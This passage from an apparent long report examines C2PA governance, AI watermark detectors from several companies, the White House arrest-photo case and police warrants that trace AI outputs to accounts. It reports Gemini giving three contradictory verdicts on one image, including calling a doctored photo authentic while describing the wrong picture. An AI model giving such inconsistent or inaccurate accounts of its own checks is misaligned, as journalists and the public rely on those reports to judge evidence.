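C2PA is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit that hosts standards work within the Linux Foundation. More than 300 organizations, institutions and individuals take part, but a steering committee, which had 11 members in September 2025, governs the project. The founding members were Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic. Google and Sony were on the committee by the time OpenAI joined in May 2024 (C2PA, 2024), and Meta joined that September (Linux Foundation, *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee*, 2024). TikTok, already an ordinary member, joined the committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026). The committee includes companies that make AI generators, cameras and editing software, and companies that own the largest social platforms.

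Under the charter, which the Joint Development Foundation publishes with the membership forms, the committee decides by consensus. If it can't reach consensus, a proposal needs votes from three quarters of the members who have attended at least half of the last four meetings. With 11 members voting, that means nine votes, so any three companies can block a proposal. New members need the committee's approval. As of mid-2025, a steering seat cost $27,000 a year and general membership $5,000, both on top of a separate Linux Foundation membership. Contributors pay nothing but can't vote when a decision goes to a supermajority vote.

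Someone who disagrees with a committee decision can appeal in writing to the chairperson, who considers the appeal with the same committee and must answer "within a reasonable time". The charter provides for no outside reviewer, although it places legal disputes in the courts of Delaware. Members need approval to disclose what they learn in meetings, even though the charter describes that information as non-confidential. Outsiders therefore depend on what the committee chooses to publish to learn why it made a decision.

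The conformance program, which opened in June 2025, applies this authority to individual products. It maintains lists of approved certification authorities and approved products. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, a camera maker or software company fills out a form, signs a legal agreement with C2PA, supplies evidence such as diagrams and documentation, and answers questions from the program's staff. If the program accepts the product, the company can buy a signing certificate from a listed authority. The certificate records the security level the product reached. Since July 2025 the program has required certificates made specifically for C2PA, so a publisher can't reuse the one that secures its website.

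C2PA describes the program as open to the public, and companies can apply without being members or paying a license fee, so it isn't limited to insiders. Certification authorities set their own prices, which vary with the security level. In the first phase, applicants assessed themselves. Perry, who helped design the program, acknowledged in May 2025 that C2PA could not yet check whether companies really followed the specification. He and Scouten later showed a plan for independent assessment in the second quarter of 2026, with a question mark after the date. At least at first, then, being on the list was evidence that a company had made a legally binding promise, but weaker evidence that anyone had tested its product.

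The steering committee governs the program, and a task force of C2PA members administers it. So some of the companies that set the admission rules also make products that need admission. The agreements with applicants provide for mediation and dispute resolution, which gives a rejected company more recourse than the charter's appeal to the chairperson.

Replacing one trust list with another can change the status of photographs that nobody has altered. Before the program existed, C2PA's checking website relied on an interim list, which C2PA froze on January 1, 2026. Files signed under that list remain valid by the older rules, and the website shows them with a notice, but other checking tools may not use the list. The same signed photograph can therefore pass in one tool and fail in another, depending on whether the toolmaker chooses to accept the interim list.

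### Nikon revokes its certificates

C2PA can also revoke entries on both of its lists, and certificate issuers can revoke individual certificates. The best-known revocation case so far began on August 27, 2025, when Nikon (2025) released new software for its Z6III camera that let it sign photographs. Within days Adam Horshack, a member of the photography forum DPReview, showed how to defeat the authenticity check without breaking any cryptography. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, he used the camera's multiple-exposure function, which combines several shots into one picture.

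Nikon confirmed the fault on September 4 and suspended the service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduced an email from later that month, in which Nikon told registered users that it would revoke the certificates. The revocation covered every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension, and Nikon told customers that they could no longer use the credentials on images signed with them as proof of provenance, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported. The case illustrates an issuer's power, since Nikon made the decision itself, not C2PA. Photographers who had done nothing wrong lost their proof along with anyone who had exploited the flaw, but Nikon had little alternative, since nobody could tell the legitimate signatures from the others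 by looking at them.

The decision also didn't take effect everywhere. Horshack found that other checking sites still accepted his falsified images, according to heise online's *Photo news*, and PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) made the same point in its title. One difficulty is that the standard has tools check whether a certificate was in force when the device signed. This rule protects old photographs when certificates expire, but it works badly in a case like Nikon's, because the certificates were in force when the camera signed the fakes. A tool also can't act on a revocation until it has looked it up or received notice of it. It isn't clear how much each of these problems contributed, but for a newsroom, whether an image counts as "trusted" can depend on which site it uses and how recently that site updated its information.

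A single manufacturer's revocation affects its own customers. If C2PA removed a certification authority from its list, checking tools that follow the list could stop trusting the products of every company that bought certificates from that authority. Removal would be the right response if the authority had issued certificates carelessly, but it would also be the most consequential decision the program could make.

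### Platforms can remove the record

Most people never see the original file, because platforms resize and compress uploads. This changes the file's bytes, so the hash in the record no longer matches. A platform that fully supported the standard could sign a new record stating that it had resized the picture and listing the original as an ingredient. C2PA acknowledges that other platforms routinely remove or corrupt the record. Its remedy is to store a copy of the record elsewhere and retrieve it using a watermark or fingerprint, but whoever runs the storage sets its own rules.

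The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested whether platforms preserve Content Credentials. Reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that its credentials named OpenAI as the issuer, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers anything, with a notice in the description, which people see only if they click through. It read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI. One clip can't show how often each platform fails, but the result leaves little doubt that removal is the default. The Post also found that Sora's developer version added no Content Credentials.

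Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, were all on C2PA's steering committee when their platforms removed the record. Andrew Jenks, who chairs C2PA, responded that users must have access to information about how content was made and that the industry "must continue evolving our approaches". Google's spokesperson said adoption would take time.

In a larger test, the online publication Indicator checked whether platforms label AI content, by whatever means they recognize it. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, about 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labeled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own tools. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings and said that labeling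 would improve.

Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only one of the five platforms that hadn't improved since the first audit. The size of the improvement on the other four is uncertain because the two samples differ.

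These figures describe an easy case, because the testers didn't hide the content's origin from the software and used well-known generators whose makers had promised to mark their output. Some of the failures occurred because the companies used different marks. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, a report by a standards body for the news industry, Meta AI used an older type of metadata, which Instagram recognized on some images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't. Pinterest recognized the C2PA records from OpenAI's tools but not those from Google's. C2PA promises that its conformance program "guarantees interoperability" among listed products, but these results show that the guarantee helps little when a platform doesn't read the record or the generator doesn't write one.

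A platform that reads the record doesn't have to show it to viewers, either. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. A platform can therefore know from the signature that a video is synthetic and not tell its viewers. Legal duties, covered in a later section, only partly address this. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) notes that recent transparency rules focus on those who create content and merely encourage platforms to preserve the marks.

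### Who is left out, and who is exposed

Signed metadata is meant to help honest sources show that their media is authentic, so it matters who can obtain a signature. In *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*, Pfefferkorn (2025) notes that signing cameras are so expensive that mostly professionals are likely to use them. She also lists industry capture and human rights concerns among the objections to C2PA, but describes the wider effort to authenticate media as progress.

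To publish under a verified name, a newsroom can join IPTC's list of verified news publishers, which requires a credential from IPTC and a certificate in the same organization's name, normally from one of five named authorities. A large broadcaster can assign someone to this, but it is a burden in money and time for a two-person local site, and the process doesn't accommodate freelancers without an organization. The Creator Assertions Working Group has a different route for individuals, in which a company such as a software vendor checks a person's social media accounts, website or identity document and then signs on that person's behalf. Independent journalists can use it, but their proof of identity then depends on that company.

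People who can't or won't sign could lose credibility even if nobody accuses them of anything. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, points out that the absence of C2PA metadata can count against a file. A bystander's phone video of a police shooting may have no record because the phone doesn't sign, or because the app that delivered the video removed it. If editors come to expect a signature, that video starts at a disadvantage to footage from an official camera that signs. The platform audits are a strong argument against treating a missing record as suspicious, since so many genuine records never reach the viewer.

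Witnesses who do sign risk being identified. A record can contain the time and GPS position of a shot, which in a small town or a guarded building may be enough to identify whoever took it. C2PA says that its core specification doesn't support naming individuals or organizations, to preserve privacy, and that extensions that do are for communities that understand the risk. The specification also allows people to remove sensitive assertions and strongly encourages toolmakers to let creators control what the record includes.

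This reply is convincing about names but less convincing about everything else. Manufacturers can ignore encouragement, and World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that products could override the privacy guidance. It adds that C2PA's own analysis of possible harms acknowledges loss of control over personal information and "enforced suppression of speech". A government could, for example, require journalists to use the optional signature to attach their identities before they publish.

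A witness can already reduce the exposure by giving the file to a trusted newsroom, which removes the location and signs the published version under its own name. The audience then relies on the newsroom, much as it does with any anonymous source, but this works only for witnesses who can reach a newsroom with a certificate. Perry and Scouten describe a more ambitious proposal, in which software would create a separate key pair for every file and privately record which key belongs to which file. A photographer could then prove years later that they had made one picture without revealing that they had made any other. In November 2025 the working group was still discussing the idea.

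## How companies have granted and refused access to detection

Platforms remove most signed records, so a journalist with a suspicious file usually needs a detector, often one that belongs to the company whose AI may have made the file. Until late 2025, the big companies used these detectors only internally or shared them with selected testers. Several have since opened detectors for images, audio or video to the public, but no big company has done so for text.

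### Google's portal opens in stages

Google started SynthID in August 2023 as a trial for a small group of cloud customers who used its image generator, Imagen. According to PPC Land, this came five weeks after several large technology companies promised the White House they would work on provenance. Journalists had no dedicated portal until May 20, 2025, when Google announced the SynthID Detector and invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waitlist. It also announced a partnership with GetReal Security, a content verification company, so that others could detect SynthID watermarks.

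Google next put the check into products people already used. Richardson, in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, announced that anyone could ask Gemini whether Google's AI had made or edited an image, and Google later added the check to Search and Chrome. The portal opened to everyone on October 7, 2026. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presented it as a standalone platform for content made with Google's AI or the tools of its partners, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon". Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. When Simons asked whether people could log in another way or check files without logging in, a Google representative repeated that those three accounts were the only option.

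In the 2025 announcement, Google promised that the portal would also check text within weeks of the launch. Google DeepMind's page on the open portal lists only images, video and audio, even though Google marks the text that Gemini writes.

Google's posts reported more than 10 billion marked items in May 2025 and more than 20 billion when the check reached the Gemini app. By May 2026 the total had passed 100 billion images and videos, and people had used the check in Gemini more than 50 million times, according to Windows Report's *Google Expands AI Verification Tools Across Gemini, Search, Chrome, and Pixel*. That is about one check for every 2,000 marked items. Voss's *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (2026) reports more than a million requests a day across Google's services, so use has probably grown since May. These figures don't measure how often the answers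 were right.

### OpenAI opens a checker for images and restricts the one for text

In 2023 OpenAI withdrew its first detector, a classifier for AI-written text, because of its low accuracy, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. By 2024 it had a text watermark that slightly changed how ChatGPT chose words, and a separate tool to detect it, but it released neither. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* attributes this caution partly to how easily the watermark could be evaded and partly to its possible effects on non-English speakers, who may use a chatbot to improve their English.

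In May 2026 OpenAI began using a competitor's technology, SynthID, to mark images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its developer interface, in addition to attaching Content Credentials, which it had done since 2024. It also opened a website where anyone can check an image, which OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) describes as the company's first public verification tool. The site later began accepting audio but doesn't accept video, so some journalists upload screenshots from a clip and hope that these still carry a mark.

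OpenAI's site reads only OpenAI's marks, and Gemini reads only Google's. Between May and October 2026, a journalist without access to Google's portal could ask Gemini about a ChatGPT picture and learn only that Google's AI hadn't made it. Although both companies used the same watermarking technology, the journalist had to think of checking OpenAI's site too.

OpenAI returned to text watermarking on October 5, 2026, in response to new European rules. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI said it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex in the EU within weeks and leave text elsewhere unmarked by default. Developers in any country could turn the mark on. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that only researchers and expert organizations may apply to use the detector, and that OpenAI decides case by case. The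 detector shows whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, but doesn't identify the user or reveal the conversation.

OpenAI published test results for the method, which it calls textGrain. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector found about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, and detection fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed. The 80% rate at 200 tokens is about twice what Nemecek and colleagues measured for SynthID-Text, but they used different models and texts, so the gap doesn't establish which method is better. OpenAI says textGrain matched or exceeded the other approaches it tried, including SynthID, but gives no figures for that comparison.

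### Anthropic marks text before outsiders can check it

Anthropic went further than OpenAI in marking. It marks text from Claude models released on or after August 2, 2026, in every country and through every access route, including its website, developer interface and partner cloud services, and the mark doesn't encode the customer's identity (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic also attaches signed metadata to files that Claude generates (United Nations University, *Provenance, Not Proof*).

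For the first weeks, nobody outside Anthropic could check text for Claude's watermark. The company promised a detection interface, which it has since opened as a private preview for eligible organizations. The delay matters because, as Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, Anthropic also marks text that Claude only proofread, which the Act exempts, while a fully AI-written article can appear without a label. Someone who asked Claude to correct the commas in a job application can't check whether the result is marked before sending it to an employer, who may one day be able to check.

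Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*, reported for the news site EUobserver on December 2, four months after the European rules took effect, that big technology companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had written a text. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, told the site that he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. Platforms have meanwhile turned to forensic classifiers. The newsletter host Substack has built in a classifier from the company Pangram, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

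### Previews from Meta and TikTok, and NVIDIA's video detector

In July 2026 Meta released a public preview of a detector together with its new image generator, Muse Image. The detector looks for Content Seal, Meta's own watermark, and Meta said on its website that the detector could identify the company's images even after cropping.

Reuters tested that statement the same week. *Meta's AI detector fails on cropped AI images* (2026), Hiru News' full reprint of the Reuters story, describes 40 images that Reuters made with Muse Image. The detector verified all 40 originals, but after Reuters cropped each one to between a third and a half of its size, it failed to verify 22 of them (55%). With so few images, the true failure rate for similar crops could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%, but even 40% is a poor result for such a common alteration. Because all the images came from Meta,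 the test measured missed marks and not false alarms. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be a great leap from catching none.

TikTok launched its own preview that summer with little publicity. The tool combines signed metadata with invisible watermarks to recognize images and videos made with TikTok, the video editor CapCut and other products of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. According to EBU Spotlight (2026), it is too early to judge how well the tool works.

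NVIDIA's Synthetic Video Detector is a forensic classifier, so it can check videos with or without a mark. The European Broadcasting Union's staff had mixed results with the demonstration version, the only one open to the general public.

The table gives the terms as of early December 2026. The entries for Meta, TikTok and NVIDIA are older and are based on the broadcasting union's comparison from the summer.

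| Tool | What it reads | Who may use it | What the result shows | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao in images, video and audio | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account | Whether the file carries a mark, with marked parts highlighted | No text; heavy compression or editing can hide the mark |
| Gemini, Search and Chrome | Google's own SynthID marks; Gemini also checks Content Credentials | Anyone | An answer in words | Gemini has given contradictory answers about one image |
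| OpenAI's verification site | OpenAI's SynthID marks and Content Credentials in images and audio | Anyone | Whether the file carries signals linked to OpenAI | No video; misses files made before marking began |
| OpenAI's text detector | OpenAI's text watermark | Researchers and expert organizations that OpenAI approves | Whether it finds the mark | Weak on short, edited or mathematical text |
| Anthropic's text detector | Claude's text watermark | Eligible organizations, in a private preview | That Claude may have processed the text | Also flags text that Claude only proofread |
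| Meta's preview | Content Seal marks in images, video and audio | Anyone | Whether Meta's AI made the file | Missed over half of heavily cropped images; 50 MB limit for video |
| TikTok's preview | Content Credentials and hidden marks in images and video from ByteDance's tools | Anyone | Whether ByteDance's AI made or edited the file | Limits of 20 MB for images and 100 MB for video |
| NVIDIA's Synthetic Video Detector | Statistical traces in video from a wide range of generators | Broadcasters, news agencies and moderators; a demonstration for others | A score for each frame and a probability for the whole video | Video only; 100 MB limit in the demonstration |

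### The White House arrest photo

On January 22, 2026, Kristi Noem, the US homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney and activist in Minnesota. Levy Armstrong looked composed in it, but about half an hour later the official White House account on X posted the same scene with her in tears.

Reporters could establish without a detector that the second picture was false. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) compared it with Noem's and used image search engines to confirm that the altered version had appeared first on the White House account. Levy Armstrong's attorney, who was present at the arrest, said that she hadn't cried. The White House didn't dispute the alteration, and its spokesman wrote that "the memes will continue". The Intercept wanted to know which tool had made the change.

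Google told people on its website to ask Gemini that question. The Intercept uploaded the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's photograph. Gemini answered that, according to SynthID, Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the first two, and that the third appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story attributing the alteration to Google's tools.

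A few hours later, a Google spokesperson told the reporters that the company couldn't reproduce the result, and asked them to send the files and try again. On the second attempt, Gemini didn't mention SynthID, although the reporters had asked for it by name. It called the White House picture "an authentic photograph" and described a woman looking stoic. Less than an hour later, on a third attempt, Gemini answered that SynthID had found no sign of Google's AI, but that other companies' AI might have made the picture. The Intercept reported all three answers in *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) and changed the headline and text of its first story.

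The three answers can't all be right. The first may have been a false alarm, or the picture may have carried a mark that the third check missed. Gemini may also have written some of its answers without relying on the detector. That seems likely for the second answer, which described the wrong picture. It is possible even for the first, because Gemini could have compared the other two pictures with Noem's photograph and worked out which ones were doctored. Chatbots do misjudge images when they go by appearance. NDTV's *When AI Tries To Identify AI* (2025) describes a case from the Philippines in which a chatbot failed to recognize that a viral picture of a lawmaker was fabricated, even though it had generated the picture itself.

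Google's records offered the best chance of deciding between these explanations. The reporters hadn't saved the exact wording of their first prompt, which made the result harder to reproduce, but they gave Google the files and a description of the prompt so it could find the queries in its logs. Google's spokesperson kept asking whether the reporters could repeat the first result and finally wrote, "Sorry, don't have anything for you." The public still doesn't know whether Google's software made the altered picture. A newsroom repeating the exercise today could use the open portal, which gives users access to the detector without a chatbot in between, and would be wise to save every prompt and answer.

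### Why companies open or withhold a detector

OpenAI says it keeps its text detector off the public web because of the risk of errors. Wrong accusations are a serious concern, but withholding the detector doesn't stop schools from making them, because a school can buy a forensic classifier instead. A student flagged by that classifier then has no access to the provider's own evidence.

Security explains less of this decision than it might seem. OpenAI's text detector returns only a yes/no verdict, which gave forgers very little help in tests by Milis and colleagues. OpenAI also plans to release the watermarking technology as open source.

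Fear of losing customers is harder to document, because companies seldom admit to it. Some users cancelled their subscriptions after Anthropic announced its text mark. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) notes that many people were upset even though Google already appeared to be doing something similar with Gemini's text. Less than two months later, OpenAI limited its own mark to the EU by default, saying this gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". A company that wanted to avoid Anthropic's experience would have made the same choice. Customers have more to fear from a mark once employers and teachers can check for it, so the risk of losing customers is a reason to restrict access to the detector as well as a reason not to mark text.

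Concern for its reputation can lead a company either to open its detector or to keep it private. In March 2026 Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Meta's platforms, called on the company to invest in stronger detection tools, and Meta named AI transparency as one of its priorities for the US midterm elections. The July preview let Meta show progress on both. It also let Reuters run a test with an embarrassing result within days, a risk that companies avoid by keeping their detectors private.

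Regulation seems to have been the strongest influence on the 2026 decisions about text, given their timing. OpenAI and Anthropic both presented their text marks as responses to the European rules that took effect on August 2, which a later section covers. Regulation explains the decisions about images less well, because Google had already opened Gemini's image check to everyone in late 2025.

### Gaps in coverage, access and appeal

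Someone with an unexplained image now has to try at least three detectors, from Google, Meta and TikTok. Adding more providers won't necessarily help. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that all offer the same open model and each mark its output with their own key to comply with European law. A reader would have to query all hundred systems to check one post. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts, and the errors were independent, at least one would flag a human-written text about 63% of the time.

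Almost anyone can check a picture, but only organizations that a provider approves can check text, and a person accused of using AI is unlikely to qualify. Using an open portal can also expose confidential work. A reporter who signs in to Google's portal and uploads an unpublished photograph gives the company a chance to learn what the newsroom is investigating, even if the investigation is about Google.

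Researchers lose a use of watermarks that might suit them better than judging single files. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, accept much of the criticism that watermarks are weak evidence about one item, and propose using them to measure how much synthetic content a whole platform contains. They compare this with testing wastewater to follow a disease through a town. If a detector finds a share d of marked texts and wrongly flags a share f of the others, a researcher who sees it flag a share r of all texts can estimate the marked share p:

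p = (r − f) ÷ (d − f)

Suppose a detector flags 8.9% of the posts on a website. If it catches 80% of watermarked posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which are OpenAI's figures for 200-token passages, then about 10% of the posts carry the mark. But if people had typically changed a quarter of the words, so that detection was 17%, the same 8.9% would mean that about 49% of the posts had come from the model. To use this method, researchers would therefore have to scan posts in bulk and know how well the detector works on edited text. For a commercial text watermark, only the provider can grant bulk access, and it is best placed to measure the effect of editing.

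People who receive a wrong answer can challenge it only informally. Google updated its detector after Full Fact's report on the five politicians' images, but The Intercept supplied its files and got no explanation. A private person whose own photograph was labeled AI-made would have less influence than either organization, since both are established and have a public voice.

### The liar's dividend

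Uncertain answers also help people who want to deny real evidence, a benefit the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the liar's dividend. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a person caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake, and needs only to leave the audience unsure.

A detector that could confirm that media was genuine would reduce the dividend, but a watermark detector can't do that, and any result it gives can be used to support a denial. If it reports a mark on a genuine photograph, the denier has what looks like technical proof. If it reports no mark, the denier can claim that someone removed the mark or used a generator that doesn't add one. When results conflict, as they did for the arrest photo, each side can quote the one it prefers.

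Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph could even add the mark themselves, by running the photograph through one of Google's AI editing tools, changing a trivial detail and circulating the marked copy. The Ro Khanna photograph went through a similar process, but without intent to deceive. The highlighting in Google's portal would expose the trick if only one corner carried the mark, but not if the editing tool had redrawn and marked the whole image.

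It is uncertain how much detectors add to the problem, since people doubted the genuine photograph of Mitch McConnell without using one. Officials who post altered pictures also contribute. Fortune (2026) describes the arrest photo as part of a deluge of AI-edited imagery and reports alarm that the administration is blurring the line between real and fake. Each realistic fake from an official account makes it easier to dismiss genuine pictures, including those that embarrass the government. The surest reply to a false denial is evidence that doesn't depend on a detector, such as an earlier copy or a witness. Levy Armstrong had both, but if Noem had not posted the original first, readers would have had to weigh the word of Levy Armstrong's attorney against a picture that Gemini had classified as authentic on its second attempt.

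## Tracing a file to a user, and what transparency reports disclose

A perfect detector could have shown whether Google's software altered the White House arrest photo, but not who typed the instruction. Identifying that person requires searching the provider's user records, which only the provider can do. Police with the right legal document can force a company to run the search. The public usually learns of these searches much later, from unsealed court files or the figures companies publish about government requests.

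### From the file back to the account

The most direct way to trace a file to a user is to search generation logs. If a provider stores each output with the account that requested it, an employee can search for a distinctive passage and find the account without a watermark. This works only while the provider keeps the data, and courts can affect how long that is. During The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations indefinitely. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), that duty ended on September 26, 2025, although the newspaper still wanted OpenAI to preserve one set of data from the preceding months.

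If a picture has been cropped or screenshotted, the provider can instead search the fingerprints it has stored for the closest match and look up the account recorded with it. This may lead to several accounts, because two customers can request nearly the same picture, or one can upload another's picture for a small edit.

A provider can also put the account number into the watermark's payload. The 136 bits in Google's partner version are more than enough, since 30 bits can number a billion accounts. The software would need some of the remaining bits for error checking, because a single misread bit could otherwise point to a different customer. An account number in the file also creates a privacy risk whether or not the police are involved, because anyone able to read the payload could see that two anonymous pictures came from the same account, even without knowing whose it was.

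With text, which has less room for a payload, a provider could give every customer a separate watermark key and test a suspect passage against all of them. The difficulty is the number of tests. If each test wrongly reports a match with probability f, and the provider has n customers who had nothing to do with the text, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If the provider has a million customers, each with their own key, a passage written by a person would match about 10,000 keys at the 1% false-positive rate common in detection research. At a rate of one in a million, the chance of accusing at least one innocent customer would still be 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a false-positive rate of about one in 100 million.

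Such a strict threshold requires much longer texts. A rough calculation, which assumes that scores vary equally in marked and unmarked texts, suggests that a detector would need more than 2,000 tokens to find the same share of marked texts that Nemecek and colleagues found with 400 tokens at the 1% rate. Most chatbot answers, emails and social media posts are far shorter. A provider could test fewer keys by using its logs to select accounts active on a certain day, but with such logs it may not need the keys.

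All four methods lead to an account, which may not identify a person. The account holder may have shared a password, or someone else may have copied the picture and posted it with a false caption. If the file came from an app built on the provider's model, the account may belong to the app's developer, and investigators have to ask the developer which of its users made the request.

### Promises about the watermark don't cover the logs

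OpenAI and Anthropic say their text watermarks don't reveal who the user is, though outsiders can't confirm this without inspecting the keys. Even if that is true, a text may still be traceable, because both companies hold account data and conversations that they disclose to police. Whether a ChatGPT text can be traced therefore also depends on how long OpenAI keeps the conversation and how well it can search its archive.

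Little is public about either. After the first known warrant for ChatGPT data, Riana Pfefferkorn, a surveillance-law researcher at Stanford, asked in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (2025) how far back OpenAI can search for a particular prompt or response, how burdensome the search is, and whether free and paid plans differ.

### What US police need to get user data

The main US statute is the Stored Communications Act, which limits what companies may disclose about their customers and sets out how the government can compel disclosure. Investigators have three main tools. With a subpoena, which a prosecutor or agency can usually issue without a judge, they can obtain basic details such as a name, email address and payment information. A court order requires a judge to find specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an investigation, and it also covers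 further records of how someone used an account. A search warrant requires a judge to find probable cause, and it can cover content, meaning the prompts and the model's answers.

Congress wrote the Act long before chatbots existed, so lawyers have had to argue that it covers them. Pfefferkorn (2026) notes in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that courts have treated exchanges between browsers and websites as electronic communications for over 20 years, even though one end is a computer. Prompts and responses should therefore qualify too. She adds that the affidavit behind the ChatGPT warrant cited the Act, but concedes that the agent may have copied standard wording.

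Company policies mostly follow this reading. OpenAI (2026) promises in its policy for government agencies to disclose user data only under valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, and it requires a warrant or equivalent for content. Microsoft also requires at least a warrant or equivalent for content but accepts a subpoena for other data, according to its *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a looser policy. Pfefferkorn notes that the company asks for appropriate legal process "such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant" without specifically requiring a warrant for content.

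In an emergency, police can ask for data without any of these documents, and the company decides whether to help. An agency still preparing its paperwork can also have the company preserve an account's data for 90 days. Providers say they notify the user of a request unless the law forbids it or an emergency makes notice dangerous. A secrecy order can therefore leave only the company able to object.

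A private person who wants to know who made a sexual deepfake of them has to use the civil courts. OpenAI handles civil subpoenas through a separate process and doesn't count them in its reports on government requests (OpenAI, 2026).

### The first known warrants

In October 2025 the journalist Thomas Brewster reported in Forbes on a federal warrant to OpenAI in an investigation of child abuse sites on the dark web. An undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations had been chatting with a man who ran such sites. The man mentioned using ChatGPT and described particular prompts and the answers he had received. Agents didn't know which account was his, but they had text from it, including two long and distinctive responses. They used the warrant to request the account behind those responses, along with its other conversations, names, addresses and payment data.

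OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet whose contents remain secret, and the government arrested a suspect. Gizmodo noted that the prompts appeared unrelated to the crimes. The government used them only to find the account, so even harmless text can identify someone if it is unusual enough.

In the next known case, investigators started with a suspect, so they didn't need to trace a file. In January 2026 the FBI obtained a warrant for the Grok conversations of a man it suspected of harassing a couple. Court Watch, a news site that follows court filings, reported that the FBI received the prompts behind about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife. The man had also allegedly used Grok to write a complaint about the husband to his employer. The provider's logs gave investigators evidence connecting the suspect to the videos, which a watermark detector alone could not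 have provided.

### When police start from the file

The ChatGPT warrant is what lawyers call a reverse warrant, in which police start with a fact and ask a company which users fit it. Other reverse warrants have asked Google who searched for a certain phrase or whose phone was near a crime scene. Any attempt to trace an anonymous deepfake takes the same form. Such a search exposes more innocent people when the starting material is less distinctive. A search for the exact picture of Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed might return one account, while a search for everyone who asked for a picture of him in a hospital might also return cartoonists, journalists and people testing the software.

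Pfefferkorn considered the ChatGPT warrant properly limited because it sought one account and cited two long responses that only one user was likely to have received, but she worried about later warrants. OpenAI's policy requires requests to identify the account "unambiguously", and she asked how the company would apply that rule when a prompt matched many users. She also asked whether OpenAI would fight a warrant aimed at prompts about protests or abortion, and whether its chief executive's ties to the Trump administration would influence that decision.

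The Supreme Court ruled on a related question in *Chatrie* on June 29, 2026. Police investigating a 2019 robbery had made Google disclose which phones were within 150 meters of a credit union. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), six justices considered this a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. They rejected the argument that users lose this protection by sharing their location with Google, and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held it invalid because Google and the police had narrowed the list of names in several steps without a judge's supervision.

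The ruling concerned location data, so its effect on prompts is unsettled. It weakens the argument that prompts have no protection because users gave them to a company, but it doesn't establish that a warrant can lawfully cover a search of everyone's prompts. The law professor Paul Ohm, whose work Pfefferkorn discusses, argues that the Stored Communications Act probably doesn't authorize reverse searches at all. Jackson's objection would apply with some force to fingerprints, because the provider's staff would decide how close a match has to be before an account goes on the list.

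Companies also decide what data there is to search. After Google began complying with warrants for location data, these warrants grew to more than a quarter of all those it received in the United States. Google later moved the data from its servers to users' phones, so it no longer has the data to hand over. An AI company could similarly limit searches by deleting its logs sooner, which would protect both innocent users and people who make deepfakes.

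### Reports that providers must make without a warrant

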